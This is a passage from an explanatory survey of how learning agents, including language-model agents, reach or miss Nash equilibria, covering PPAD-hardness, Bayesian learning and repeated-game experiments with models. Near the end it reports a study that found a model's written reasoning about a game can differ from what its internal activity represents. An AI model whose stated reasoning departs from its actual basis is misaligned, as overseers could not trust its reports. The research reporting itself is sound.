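In the real puzzle, we have two small circuits instead of a map of the arrows. One computes the next point, and the other computes the previous point. With 100-bit labels, there are about $10^{30}$ points. We can follow the line from the known start, but it may pass through a large share of them before it ends.

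PPAD is the class of problems that we can translate into End-of-a-Line in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD because the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds one by following the same kind of path as in End-of-a-Line. In the 2000s, two teams (Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng) proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, meaning that we can translate any End-of-a-Line puzzle into a game whose equilibria give a solution to the puzzle. A polynomial-time method for finding equilibria would therefore let us solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Computer scientists write this as P = PPAD and generally don't expect it to be true. The usual techniques for proving problems NP-complete don't apply here because an equilibrium always exists.

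This also limits learning, because a computer can simulate learning agents. If each step were quick and the agents always got very close to equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds, the simulation would solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time. So unless P = PPAD, every learning rule with quick steps must be slow in some games.

### Could a slow rule with quick steps exist?

The PPAD-completeness of finding a Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out a learning rule that always converges to one and computes each step quickly, but sometimes needs exponentially many steps. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such rule exists unless P = PPAD.

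They prove the conjecture for Type 1. The direction of a single step gives a line that passes through the chosen equilibrium, and they show that finding an equilibrium on a given line takes only polynomial time. So if the step were quick to compute, we could find an equilibrium quickly without following the rule any further. If steps were quick to compute for Type 2, randomized algorithms could solve every NP problem in polynomial time, which would be even more surprising.

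Another of their results covers a broader range of rules. If a rule reached Nash equilibrium in every game, and both its steps and a Lyapunov function measuring its progress were quick to compute, then PPAD would equal CLS, a class of problems that we can solve by moving downhill on a continuous function. That equality would also be a surprise.

The general conjecture is harder to prove because a single step may give almost no information about where play will end up. Most proofs of this kind treat the rule as a black box, using only where it moves from various points. Biggar and colleagues show that an adversary who answers queries about these moves can always avoid revealing, within a polynomial number of queries, whether the rule converges. A proof would therefore probably need a new approach. The conjecture is plausible, but nobody can yet exclude a rule with quick steps that eventually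 reaches equilibrium in every non-degenerate game.

### How hard is an approximate equilibrium?

Learning agents rarely need an exact equilibrium, and approximate ones are easier to find. In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta gave a simple method that starts from an equilibrium of a two-player game with $n$ strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. The method draws $k$ pure strategies at random from each player's mixed strategy, and each player then uses the drawn strategies in proportion to how often each was drawn.

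If $k$ is more than $2\ln(4n)/\varepsilon^2$, there is some draw for which no strategy's payoff changes by more than ε/2. Every strategy played in the equilibrium was a best response, so its payoff is now at most ε below the best available. The result is an ε-Nash equilibrium in which all the probabilities are multiples of $1/k$. A computer can therefore find an approximate equilibrium, without being given an exact one, by trying every combination of mixed strategies with such probabilities.

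There are at most $n^{2k}$ combinations to try. Because $k$ grows with the logarithm of $n$, the running time for a fixed ε is $n^{O(\log n)}$. This is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. With 1,000 strategies, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. The method still isn't practical, because $k$ is already 1,199 with 100 strategies and an ε of 0.1.

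*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) showed that, if ETH for PPAD is true, then for some small constant ε, any algorithm that finds an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in every two-player game with n actions per player needs roughly n^(log n) time. ETH for PPAD is the hypothesis that solving End-of-a-Line takes exponential time, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent.

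Nash proved that equilibria exist by finding a fixed point of a continuous function. Rubinstein's proof instead turns a fixed-point problem into a game. He starts with an End-of-a-Line puzzle and builds a function $f$ that moves every point by a noticeable distance except near the ends of lines. In the game, Row's mixed strategy represents a point $x$ and Column's a point $y$. Row tries to match $y$, while Column tries to match $f(x)$. Both are satisfied only when $x$, $y$ and $f(x)$ are nearly the same, and such a point reveals an end of a line.

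The difficulty is to keep the game small. Each payoff can depend on only one pure strategy from each player, and each pure strategy can describe only a small part of a point. Rubinstein therefore needed a function whose output he could calculate piece by piece, using only small parts of the input. A puzzle of size $m$ then becomes a game with about $N = 2^{\sqrt m}$ strategies per player, so $m$ is about $(\log_2 N)^2$. If the puzzle takes $2^m$ steps, finding an approximate equilibrium takes about

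$$2^{(\log_2 N)^2} = N^{\log_2 N}.$$

The table summarizes what is known about two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1. Deng and colleagues attribute the polynomial-time guarantee to Li and Li (2026).

| Largest gain from deviating | Time needed to find such an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Shrinks like one over a power of $n$ | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = PPAD |
| A small constant | $n^{O(\log n)}$, and not much less if ETH for PPAD is true |
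| Slightly above 0.3095 | Polynomial |

Nobody knows where between the last two rows the problem becomes easy. It gets harder with more players. Again assuming ETH for PPAD, Deng and colleagues prove that for every ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an ε-Nash equilibrium. With payoffs between 0 and 1, no player can gain more than 1 by switching strategies, so the result rules out even a guarantee of ε = 0.99, which is barely better than choosing strategies arbitrarily, when there are enough players.

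*Pure-Circuit* (2022) introduced a problem that can be used to find exact thresholds for how closely equilibrium can be approximated efficiently in some other games. Suppose there are many players, each with two actions, and each player's payoff depends on only a few others. If everyone chooses by tossing a fair coin, nobody can gain more than 1/2 by switching. Deng and colleagues note that finding strategies with a smaller maximum gain is PPAD-hard.

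The quasi-polynomial method works only if we measure the gain in units of payoff. If we measure it as a percentage of the player's payoff, the problem can be PPAD-complete even at constant accuracy, as Daskalakis showed in *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*.

### The discoveries of October 2026

Two results that OpenAI released in October 2026 affect the answer to this question. The first, a PCP theorem for PPAD, was among 722 mathematical manuscripts released on October 6 (Fortnow, 2026). A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is written so that a checker who reads only a few random parts of it will probably notice any mistake.

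Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015) studied games with many players who each have two actions and interact with at most three others. In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, they conjectured that it is PPAD-hard to find a combination of strategies in which all but a small fraction of the players have little to gain by deviating. If the conjecture is true, learning can't quickly bring even most players close to equilibrium in every such game, unless P = PPAD.

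A PCP theorem for PPAD would also make Rubinstein's lower bound simpler to prove, through a technique called birthday repetition. Each of two players answers for a random group of about $\sqrt m$ parts of a puzzle of size $m$. The two groups probably overlap, for the same reason as in the birthday paradox, so the players' answers can be checked against each other. This leads to a game with about $2^{\sqrt m}$ strategies, as in Rubinstein's proof. But the check works only if every wrong answer causes many inconsistencies, which a PCP theorem guarantees. Rubinstein had no such theorem for PPAD, as he explained in *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017), so he needed a different method.

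According to Deng and colleagues, OpenAI's proof uses a quasilinear translation, which enlarges the puzzle only by logarithmic factors. This is essential for the lower bound because if the translation squared the puzzle's size, the game would have about $2^m$ strategies, and a bound of $2^m$ steps would be only proportional to the number of strategies.

Even with the PCP theorem, Rubinstein's bound still depends on ETH for PPAD. The theorem mainly affects results that researchers had derived from it when it was a conjecture. For example, Babichenko and colleagues had used it to show that percentage-based approximation is also hard when players may occasionally use bad strategies. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) had used it to derive a result about market equilibria.

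In late October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. This says that solving 3-SAT, a standard kind of logic puzzle with $n$ variables, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c$ above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

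ETH for PPAD is a separate hypothesis from ETH, but the new algorithm still affects it. A logic formula can describe a circuit gate by gate, so we can translate an End-of-a-Line puzzle of size $m$ into a 3-SAT puzzle whose number of variables is proportional to $m$. The algorithm then solves it with an exponent of about $m \log\log m / \sqrt{\log m}$. This would refute a version of the hypothesis that required an exponent proportional to $m$. But the actual hypothesis allows the exponent to be smaller than $m$ by a factor of any fixed power of $\log m$, so the algorithm does not refute it, as Deng and colleagues also point out.

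Rubinstein's lower bound could also hold despite a larger speedup. Its exponent has some slack, so the bound would still follow if End-of-a-Line needed only $2^{m^{1-o(1)}}$ steps, where $o(1)$ tends to zero. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about 3-SAT in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. They show that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older and weaker hypothesis that the new algorithm doesn't contradict.

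There is now less reason for confidence in ETH for PPAD. In 2016, Rubinstein thought a refutation unlikely because algorithms that only run the circuits, without using their internal structure, provably need exponential time. But the translation into 3-SAT does use that structure, and many researchers had relied on ETH itself until an algorithm refuted it.

### Searching at random

Despite these results, players can find an equilibrium by chance and then stay there. In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell described an uncoupled rule that lets players do this in every game with a pure equilibrium. If no one changed strategy between the last two rounds, and a player's own strategy was a best response, that player repeats it. Otherwise the player picks a strategy at random.

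Once the players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they all repeat it forever. From any other position, they have some chance of getting to a pure equilibrium, so with probability one they eventually will. The 2003 theorem doesn't apply to this rule because the rule is random and remembers two rounds. But with ten players, two strategies each and a single pure equilibrium, the chance of playing it in two consecutive random rounds is $1/2^{20}$, so the search takes about a million rounds on average. With 20 players, it takes about a trillion.

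Dean Foster and Peyton Young extended this kind of search to mixed equilibria. In their regret testing rule, also from 2006, each player picks a mixed strategy at random and uses it for a long period, with occasional experiments. If the experiments show another strategy would have earned clearly more, the player picks a new mixed strategy at random. Otherwise the player usually keeps the old one. Players don't need to see each other's moves or even know they have opponents.

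Strategy combinations far from equilibrium soon fail the test, while those close to equilibrium usually pass and last a long time. Foster and Young proved that in two-player games, the players spend almost all their time near equilibrium. Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi (2007) extended the result to almost all finite games with any number of players. They also gave a version in which the players' mixed strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one.

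This is the strongest reply to the claim that players can't learn Nash equilibrium, but it assumes they have unlimited time. If two players have ten strategies each, they have 18 probabilities to get right. Even if each probability had one chance in ten of being close enough, independently of the others, a random draw of all 18 would have one chance in $10^{18}$ of succeeding. The guesses don't improve over time, because a player who fails the test starts again without using anything learned from earlier failures. Hart and Mansour's result implies that with many players, every uncoupled rule needs exponentially long searches in some games.

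### Learning a correlated equilibrium instead

Another response is to aim for correlated equilibrium instead of Nash equilibrium. In every finite game, if all the agents use a rule with no swap regret, their average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. With full feedback and $n$ strategies per agent, known rules bring swap regret below ε per round in about $n \ln n / \varepsilon^2$ rounds, ignoring constant factors. For 100 strategies and an ε of 0.1, this is about 46,000 rounds, regardless of the number of players.

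None of the three obstacles applies to correlated equilibrium. To learn one, agents need to know only their own payoffs and the others' moves, and Hart and Mansour found that the communication required grows only polynomially with the number of players. Because the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear, an average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so the set has no holes. Linearity also allows linear programming to find a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

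Nash equilibrium lacks these advantages because it requires players to randomize independently. An average of two Nash equilibria, like the coin toss in the Battle of the Sexes, can correlate the players' choices, so it needn't be a Nash equilibrium. Learning agents produce such correlation without a mediator, since they all respond to the same history of play.

Hart said in 2005 that some coordination must be present in either the equilibrium concept or the learning process. Correlated equilibrium allows coordination in the concept, so uncoupled agents can learn to play it quickly, but it is a weaker prediction. Average play may approach any part of the set of correlated equilibria, which is often much larger than the set of Nash equilibria, and the agents' current play may never settle.

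## Can agents that predict each other's play learn a Nash equilibrium?

An agent that uses fictitious play ignores that its opponent is learning too. A more sophisticated agent could consider the opponent's whole plan for the repeated game, which specifies a move after every possible history, including histories the agent could bring about by changing its own behavior. The agent starts with a probability for each plan it considers possible and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round. It then chooses its own plan to maximize its expected payoff over all future rounds. Economists call this Bayesian or rational learning.

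### Two players who learn to cooperate

Suppose two such players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Payoffs lose a tenth of their value with each round of delay, so the discount factor δ is 0.9. Each player thinks the other has one of three plans: always defect, cooperate for two rounds and then defect, or keep cooperating. Under the last two plans, a player also defects forever once anyone has defected, which makes the third plan what game theorists call a grim trigger. Kalai and Lehrer used a larger version of this example, which Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

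Both players start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three plans. The table shows Row's total discounted payoff from each plan worth considering.

| Row's plan | Column always defects | Column defects from round 3 | Column uses the grim trigger | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 14 | 12.0 |
| Defect from round 2 | 9 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
| Defect from round 3 | 9 | 13.8 | 17.0 | 12.0 |
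| Grim trigger | 9 | 13.0 | 30 | 14.4 |

Row chooses the grim trigger even though it thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that Column has done the same. Column reasons the same way, so both cooperate, and Row's beliefs change as follows.

| Round | Column always defects | Column defects from round 3 | Column uses the grim trigger | Row's probability that Column cooperates this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
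| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

From round 4 onwards, both players predict each other perfectly and neither can gain by changing plans.

The outcome depends on the initial beliefs. If both players start with probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, always defecting has an expected total of 10.4 and the grim trigger has 10.1, so both defect from the start. From round 2 they predict each other perfectly. This is also an equilibrium, but much worse for both players.

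### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that this kind of convergence is general. Their players know their own payoffs, maximize their expected discounted payoffs, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability to the plans the opponents really use, the players learn to predict future play, and their play comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The result also holds under the weaker condition that no player gives zero probability to any course of events that has positive probability under the real plans.

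We can see why a tiny grain is enough by multiplying Row's probabilities for the moves that Column actually made. In the first table of beliefs, they are 0.5, 1, 0.4 and then 1 forever, and their product is 0.2, which is the probability that Row first gave to the grim trigger. In general, if Row first gives probability $w$ to Column's true plan, and that plan doesn't randomize, the product never falls below $w$. So there are at most $\log_2(1/w)$ rounds in which Column makes a move that Row thought no more than 50% likely. If $w$ is one in a million, that is at most 19 rounds, however long the game lasts. If Column's plan randomizes, Row's predictions approach the true probabilities.

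Once predictions are nearly right, a plan that is optimal given those predictions is nearly optimal against the real opponent. But players may still be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. In the example, Row never finds out whether Column would punish a defection. With two players, we can fix this by replacing each player's planned responses to deviations with the responses the other player expects. Actual play stays the same, and the modified plans form an approximate equilibrium.

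### An equilibrium of the repeated game

The players in the first example cooperate in every round, although defecting strictly dominates cooperating in any single round. Always defecting doesn't dominate the grim trigger in the repeated game, because it earns 14 instead of 30 against an opponent who uses the grim trigger. Two players who use the grim trigger are in equilibrium whenever

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{which means } \delta \ge \tfrac12.$$

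Rational learners can therefore settle permanently on strategies that iterated elimination removes from the single-round game. Domination-avoiding agents and agents with no swap regret can't, because they judge a move by what it would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, without considering how the opponent would have reacted later. If δ is 0, players care only about the current round, so in an equilibrium of the repeated game they play an equilibrium of the single-round game in every round they reach.

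Patient learners sometimes can't settle on a single-round equilibrium. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, describes two games where one player doesn't know which is being played. The repeated game has no equilibrium in which the players keep playing the single-round equilibrium of the actual game.

### Nachbar's objection

The theorem assumes that beliefs contain a grain of truth, but doesn't explain how players could come to have such beliefs. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that this is difficult. In many repeated games, if players' beliefs are diverse in a certain sense and the players optimize, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain they would not use. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result to a large class of games.

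In matching pennies, Row wins if the coins match. Let $s$ be any deterministic rule that Column thinks Row might follow. If Row's beliefs are as broad as Column's, Row thinks that Column might follow the rule $t$, which always shows the opposite of what $s$ would show next. Suppose that Row learns to predict every rule it considers possible. An optimizing Row would then learn to predict $t$ and win almost every round against it. But $s$ loses to $t$ in every round, so an optimizing Row doesn't follow $s$. An optimizing Row therefore follows none of the deterministic rules that Column considers possible.

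The argument relies on deterministic strategies, because nobody can reliably show the opposite of a fair coin toss. Nachbar therefore assumes that if the set contains randomized strategies, it also contains suitable deterministic ones.

Fictitious play is an example. Its players use the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives someone who thinks the opponent draws every move from one unknown mixed strategy. But when two such players care only about the current round, each almost always strictly prefers one side of the coin, shows that side with certainty, and later switches. Neither draws moves from a fixed mixed strategy, so each assigns zero probability to what the other is actually doing.

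### When players don't know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young's objection applies whatever kind of beliefs the players have. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young imagine two people, A and B, playing matching pennies for snacks. If both show Heads, B buys A an ice cream cone. If both show Tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes any of these snacks.

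If A is certain to show Heads, and B predicts this, then B is certain to show Tails. A should predict that too, and would then show Tails instead. Good predictions on both sides are therefore possible only if someone randomizes. But a rational player randomizes only when both sides of the coin have exactly the same expected payoff. If the history so far leads B to predict Heads from A with probability 0.127, B's tastes must satisfy

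$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake}).$$

B's prediction depends only on initial beliefs and the moves so far, and only finitely many sequences of moves are possible by any given round. If B's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy one of these equations exactly is zero. So in every round, at least one player makes a bad prediction.

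This version of the argument, which James Jordan introduced in 1993, applies to players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to patient players. Their theorem takes a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the strategies, and changes the payoffs by small random amounts. One player's gain is still almost exactly the other's loss, so if patient players predicted well, neither could expect to earn much more than zero. Both would then have to randomize for many rounds in a row, and the probability that their payoffs make them willing to is again zero. So with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

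Average play may still look like an equilibrium to an outside observer, as with fictitious play in matching pennies. The theorem also requires players to optimize exactly, so it doesn't apply to Foster and Young's later regret testing rule, which lets players randomize without being exactly indifferent.

### Weakening the conditions

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies to Nachbar that players need only learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy in a diverse set. The problem in Nachbar's argument came from the rule that always does the opposite of $s$, but an optimizing opponent might never use that rule. Norman proves that rational learning of an equilibrium is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games. Likewise, the players in our example learned to cooperate even though their beliefs covered only three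 of infinitely many plans.

Wyeth and colleagues keep the diverse beliefs and change what the players can compute. If each player predicts the other by simulating the other's program, each simulation has to run the other, so neither finishes. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this by giving every player access to the same "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program uses the oracle too. For example, a program might use the oracle to check whether it is more likely to output A than B, and then output whichever is less likely according to the oracle. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, which makes A and B equally likely.

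This device makes it possible to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the optimal responses to beliefs about the set. Bayesian players with such beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in known repeated games. Players who don't know the game can converge if they use Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, a player draws one hypothesis at random according to current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

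Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains why this approach escapes both impossibility results. The set violates Nachbar's condition about deterministic strategies, and the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two sides of the coin exactly equal in value, which Foster and Young's argument rules out. This shows that broad beliefs and optimization are logically compatible. The result is less useful for building agents, because a real program can only approximate the oracle, with unknown error, and all the players must share the same oracle, which in effect coordinates their beliefs.

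### A convergence theorem for language models

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, March 2026) applies this theory to language models. A model can form beliefs about its opponent from the history of the game in its prompt, without further training. But its choices are partly random, and Kang cites evidence that models don't reliably maximize expected payoffs, so the theorem requires less than Kalai and Lehrer's. An agent is "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and eventually comes close to a best response to them along the actual path of play. If all the agents meet this definition and also learn to predict that path, then for every ε > 0 there is a round after which play stays within ε of the play produced by some ε-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

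Kang shows that an agent can meet the best-response condition by drawing one opponent plan from its current beliefs and choosing a best response to it. If the plans have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this costs the agent at most

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

compared with using all of its beliefs. With beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, as in round 2 of our example, the bound is 0.48. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.02.

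The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent chooses from a finite list of opponent plans that must include the true one, and play must eventually expose every wrong plan that would call for a different response. But an opponent who keeps drawing plans and responding to them follows a more complicated plan than any simple rule on the list. Kang's assumption therefore leaves open Nachbar's question of how agents would acquire a grain of truth about each other.

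The theorem also excludes games like matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. With two players, the test compares two payoffs for each player. The first is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the player to when the player best responds. The second is the highest payoff the player can guarantee by committing to a pure strategy, given that the opponent best responds to it. The theorem doesn't apply if the second payoff is lower than the first for every player. In matching pennies, the first is 0 and the second is −1, so the game fails the test. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, both are 1, so it passes this test.

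Kang also considers agents that only predict the opponent's next move and best respond to it. If all the agents do this and learn to predict correctly, they reach a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. They have no reason to sustain cooperation, because they never consider how their current move will affect later ones.

### Tests in five repeated games

Kang tested these predictions on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, by having two copies play each other. Each pair played at least 200 rounds, after which the game continued with probability 0.75 after every round. There were 20 runs for each setting. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, the games were:

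- **Promo:** two sellers choose between regular prices, a promotion and a price war.
- **Samaritan:** a helper decides whether to help someone who can work or shirk.
- **Lemons:** a seller chooses high or low quality while a buyer decides whether to buy.

The model chose moves in three ways. In the direct method, it named a move with its built-in reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then chose its own. In the third, it picked the opponent's likely plan from a list, and a program simulated several replies and chose the best.

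Kang first counted how often the pair's moves in rounds 190–200 matched either a single-round equilibrium or a cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. All three methods scored 100% in every game, except that the direct method scored 0% in Lemons. This measure is lenient because in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, both mutual defection and mutual cooperation count as matches.

In the next experiment, the prompt described a cooperative plan and included an instruction to expect the opponent to follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the plan was to cooperate, answer a defection by defecting for three rounds, and then cooperate again. The method with simulations followed the cooperative path in at least 99.5% of late rounds in every game, while the other two methods never did.

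Kang then removed the payoffs from the prompt, so the agents had to learn them from noisy private observations. The table shows the percentage of late rounds that matched any of the accepted equilibria, followed by the percentage that matched the cooperative path.

| Game | Direct | Predict, then act | With simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 100 / 0 | 100 / 15.0 | 100 / 72.7 |
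| Promo | 100 / 0 | 70.9 / 3.6 | 100 / 75.9 |
| Samaritan | 69.1 / 5.0 | 60.0 / 4.5 | 90.5 / 79.1 |
| Lemons | 94.5 / 10.0 | 100 / 5.0 | 100 / 75.0 |

These results show that looking ahead matters, since all three methods received the same description of the cooperative plan. They are weaker evidence that language models reach such equilibria on their own, because the prompt supplied both the plan and the expectation that the opponent would follow it, and an outside program did the looking ahead.

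The scores also show why counting dominated choices can mislead. In Lemons, the payoffs are as follows, with the seller's first.

| | Buy | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| Low quality | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Low quality strictly dominates high quality for the seller, and once high quality is eliminated, the buyer does better by not buying. The direct method's score of 0% in the first experiment means that in every late round, either the seller offered high quality and the buyer refused, or the seller offered low quality and the buyer bought, so exactly one of the two agents used an eliminated strategy. The agents that followed the cooperative path also used eliminated strategies, but each of them earned 3 a round instead of the 0 that elimination predicts.

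### Gaps between observations, beliefs and actions

Kang's theorem assumes that agents update their beliefs coherently and learn to act on them. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested both abilities in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played a form of poker, repeated two-action games against opponents with fixed strategies, and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player tries to hide that they don't know the secret word.

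To find out what a model had inferred, they trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict hidden facts about the game from the model's internal activity, and they also asked the model directly. In four of five tasks, such as estimating an opponent's strategy or guessing an opponent's card, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers. The exception was the secret-word task, which required a different kind of probe.

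The internal estimates also gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds, became less accurate when the inference took several steps, and moved further from Bayes' rule as the game went on. The last problem is especially serious for Kalai and Lehrer's argument, which relies on beliefs improving over long periods of play.

The models often chose poor moves even when their estimates were good. Acting optimally on the beliefs that the probes found would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games. The models also favored certain action letters regardless of the payoffs. Adding the probes' estimates to the prompt changed the models' choices but didn't consistently improve their payoffs.

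The example prompt in Sobotka and colleagues' paper shows a game that one round of elimination solves. Action B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's move, while action A earns only 4.2 or 4.4. In the prompt's history, the model's side still plays A in rounds 2 and 8. One example can't establish how often this happens, but a player could make this mistake even with correct beliefs about the opponent, because B is better whatever the opponent does.

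These results come mainly from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, since probing requires access to a model's internal activity. More capable models may have smaller gaps. An outside program can also do some of the work, as it did in Kang's experiments. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (June 2026), Shen, Zhang and colleagues have models write their strategies in words. In each round, a model summarizes each player's strategies so far, then writes a best response to its summaries of the other players. Each step requires only one level of reasoning about the others. In 13 competitive and negotiation scenarios, the resulting strategies earned more against other methods and were harder to exploit.

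### Cooperation without an equilibrium

Language models can also move away from the single-round equilibrium because of how someone describes the task. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (April 2026), Yao, Chen and Zhang had copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. With two agents who each value the whole resource at 2, an agent that bids $x$ against a bid of $y$ earns

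$$\frac{2x}{x+y} - x.$$

In the only Nash equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9. This isn't an equilibrium of the single round, because either agent could earn about 1.21 by raising its bid to 0.35.

When the prompt was to maximize profit in the current round only, agents converged to the Nash equilibrium. When the prompt was to maximize total profit over several rounds, they changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on their first moves. When the prompt didn't mention the number of rounds, their play was unstable.

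A fourth prompt stated that the game would last ten rounds and that all the agents would gain if they lowered their bids by the same factor. It also included advice to signal cooperation with a low bid and to punish anyone who exploited them. The agents then cut their bids and came close to the highest possible joint payoff. In one run, an agent that had bid 0.1 against the other agent's 0.2 noted that it was already earning 0.566, more than the equilibrium payoff, and decided to keep its bid there and wait for the other agent to match it.

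Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns games without a known last round, so it doesn't explain this. In a game of ten rounds, neither agent has a reason to cooperate in the last one, so the threat of punishment can't support cooperation in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Yao and colleagues instead model each agent as maximizing its own payoff plus a weight θ times its estimate of the others' payoffs, minus a penalty for bidding differently from them. In their model, θ falls steadily as the last round approaches and drops almost to zero if an opponent stops cooperating.

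They derived these rules partly from the agents' written reasoning, in which fairness was a central theme. That reasoning may be unreliable, because Sobotka and colleagues found that what a model writes about a game can differ from what its internal activity represents. The agents' bids are firmer evidence, but they show only that the agents can cooperate after a prompt explains how.

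## Why do some pricing algorithms settle on prices that iterated elimination rules out?

When two sellers offer similar products at high prices, each can gain by charging a little less than the other. For this reason, iterated elimination rules out all but a narrow range of low prices. Many learning rules end up in that range, but some algorithms, including language models, settle well above it.

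### The pricing game

Two sellers each offer a product of quality 2 that costs 1 to make. Buyers can also buy nothing, an option with quality 0. If the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of buyers who choose seller $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{4(2-p_i)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)} + e^{4(2-p_2)} + 1},$$

and the seller's profit is $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. Economists call this logit demand. The 1 in the denominator represents the option to buy nothing, and the 4 measures how sensitive buyers are to price. If the sellers charge the same price and one then cuts its price by 0.1, it will have about one and a half times as many buyers as the other.

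As seller $i$ raises its price, its share changes at the rate $-4q_i(1-q_i)$. At the most profitable price, the derivative of profit is zero, so

$$q_i - 4(p_i-1)\,q_i(1-q_i) = 0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p_i = 1 + \frac{1}{4(1-q_i)}.$$

If both sellers satisfy this condition at the same price, that price is about 1.47, the Nash price. A monopolist who owned both products would use the same formula with the total share $q_1 + q_2$ in place of $q_i$, because buyers who switch between the products still buy from the monopolist. The monopoly price is about 1.93.

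| | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller charges 1.66, rival charges 1.93 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sellers would be better off cooperating, but each gains by undercutting the other. Here, though, no single price is always best. The best reply to a rival who charges 1.93 is 1.66, not 1.47, so elimination takes several rounds.

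### Which prices survive elimination

Suppose that sellers choose from a grid of prices with steps of size Δ. Nisan and Zerah compare each price with the next one down. If the rival charges $r$, cutting the price from $p$ to $p - Δ$ raises profit exactly when

$$\left(e^{4(p-r)} + e^{4p-8}\right)\left[(p-1)(1-e^{-4Δ}) - Δ\right] > Δ.$$

The first factor falls as $r$ rises, so a price cut is least attractive when the rival's price is high. If cutting the highest remaining price, $p$, raises profit even when the rival also charges $p$, then it raises profit against every remaining price, so $p$ is strictly dominated.

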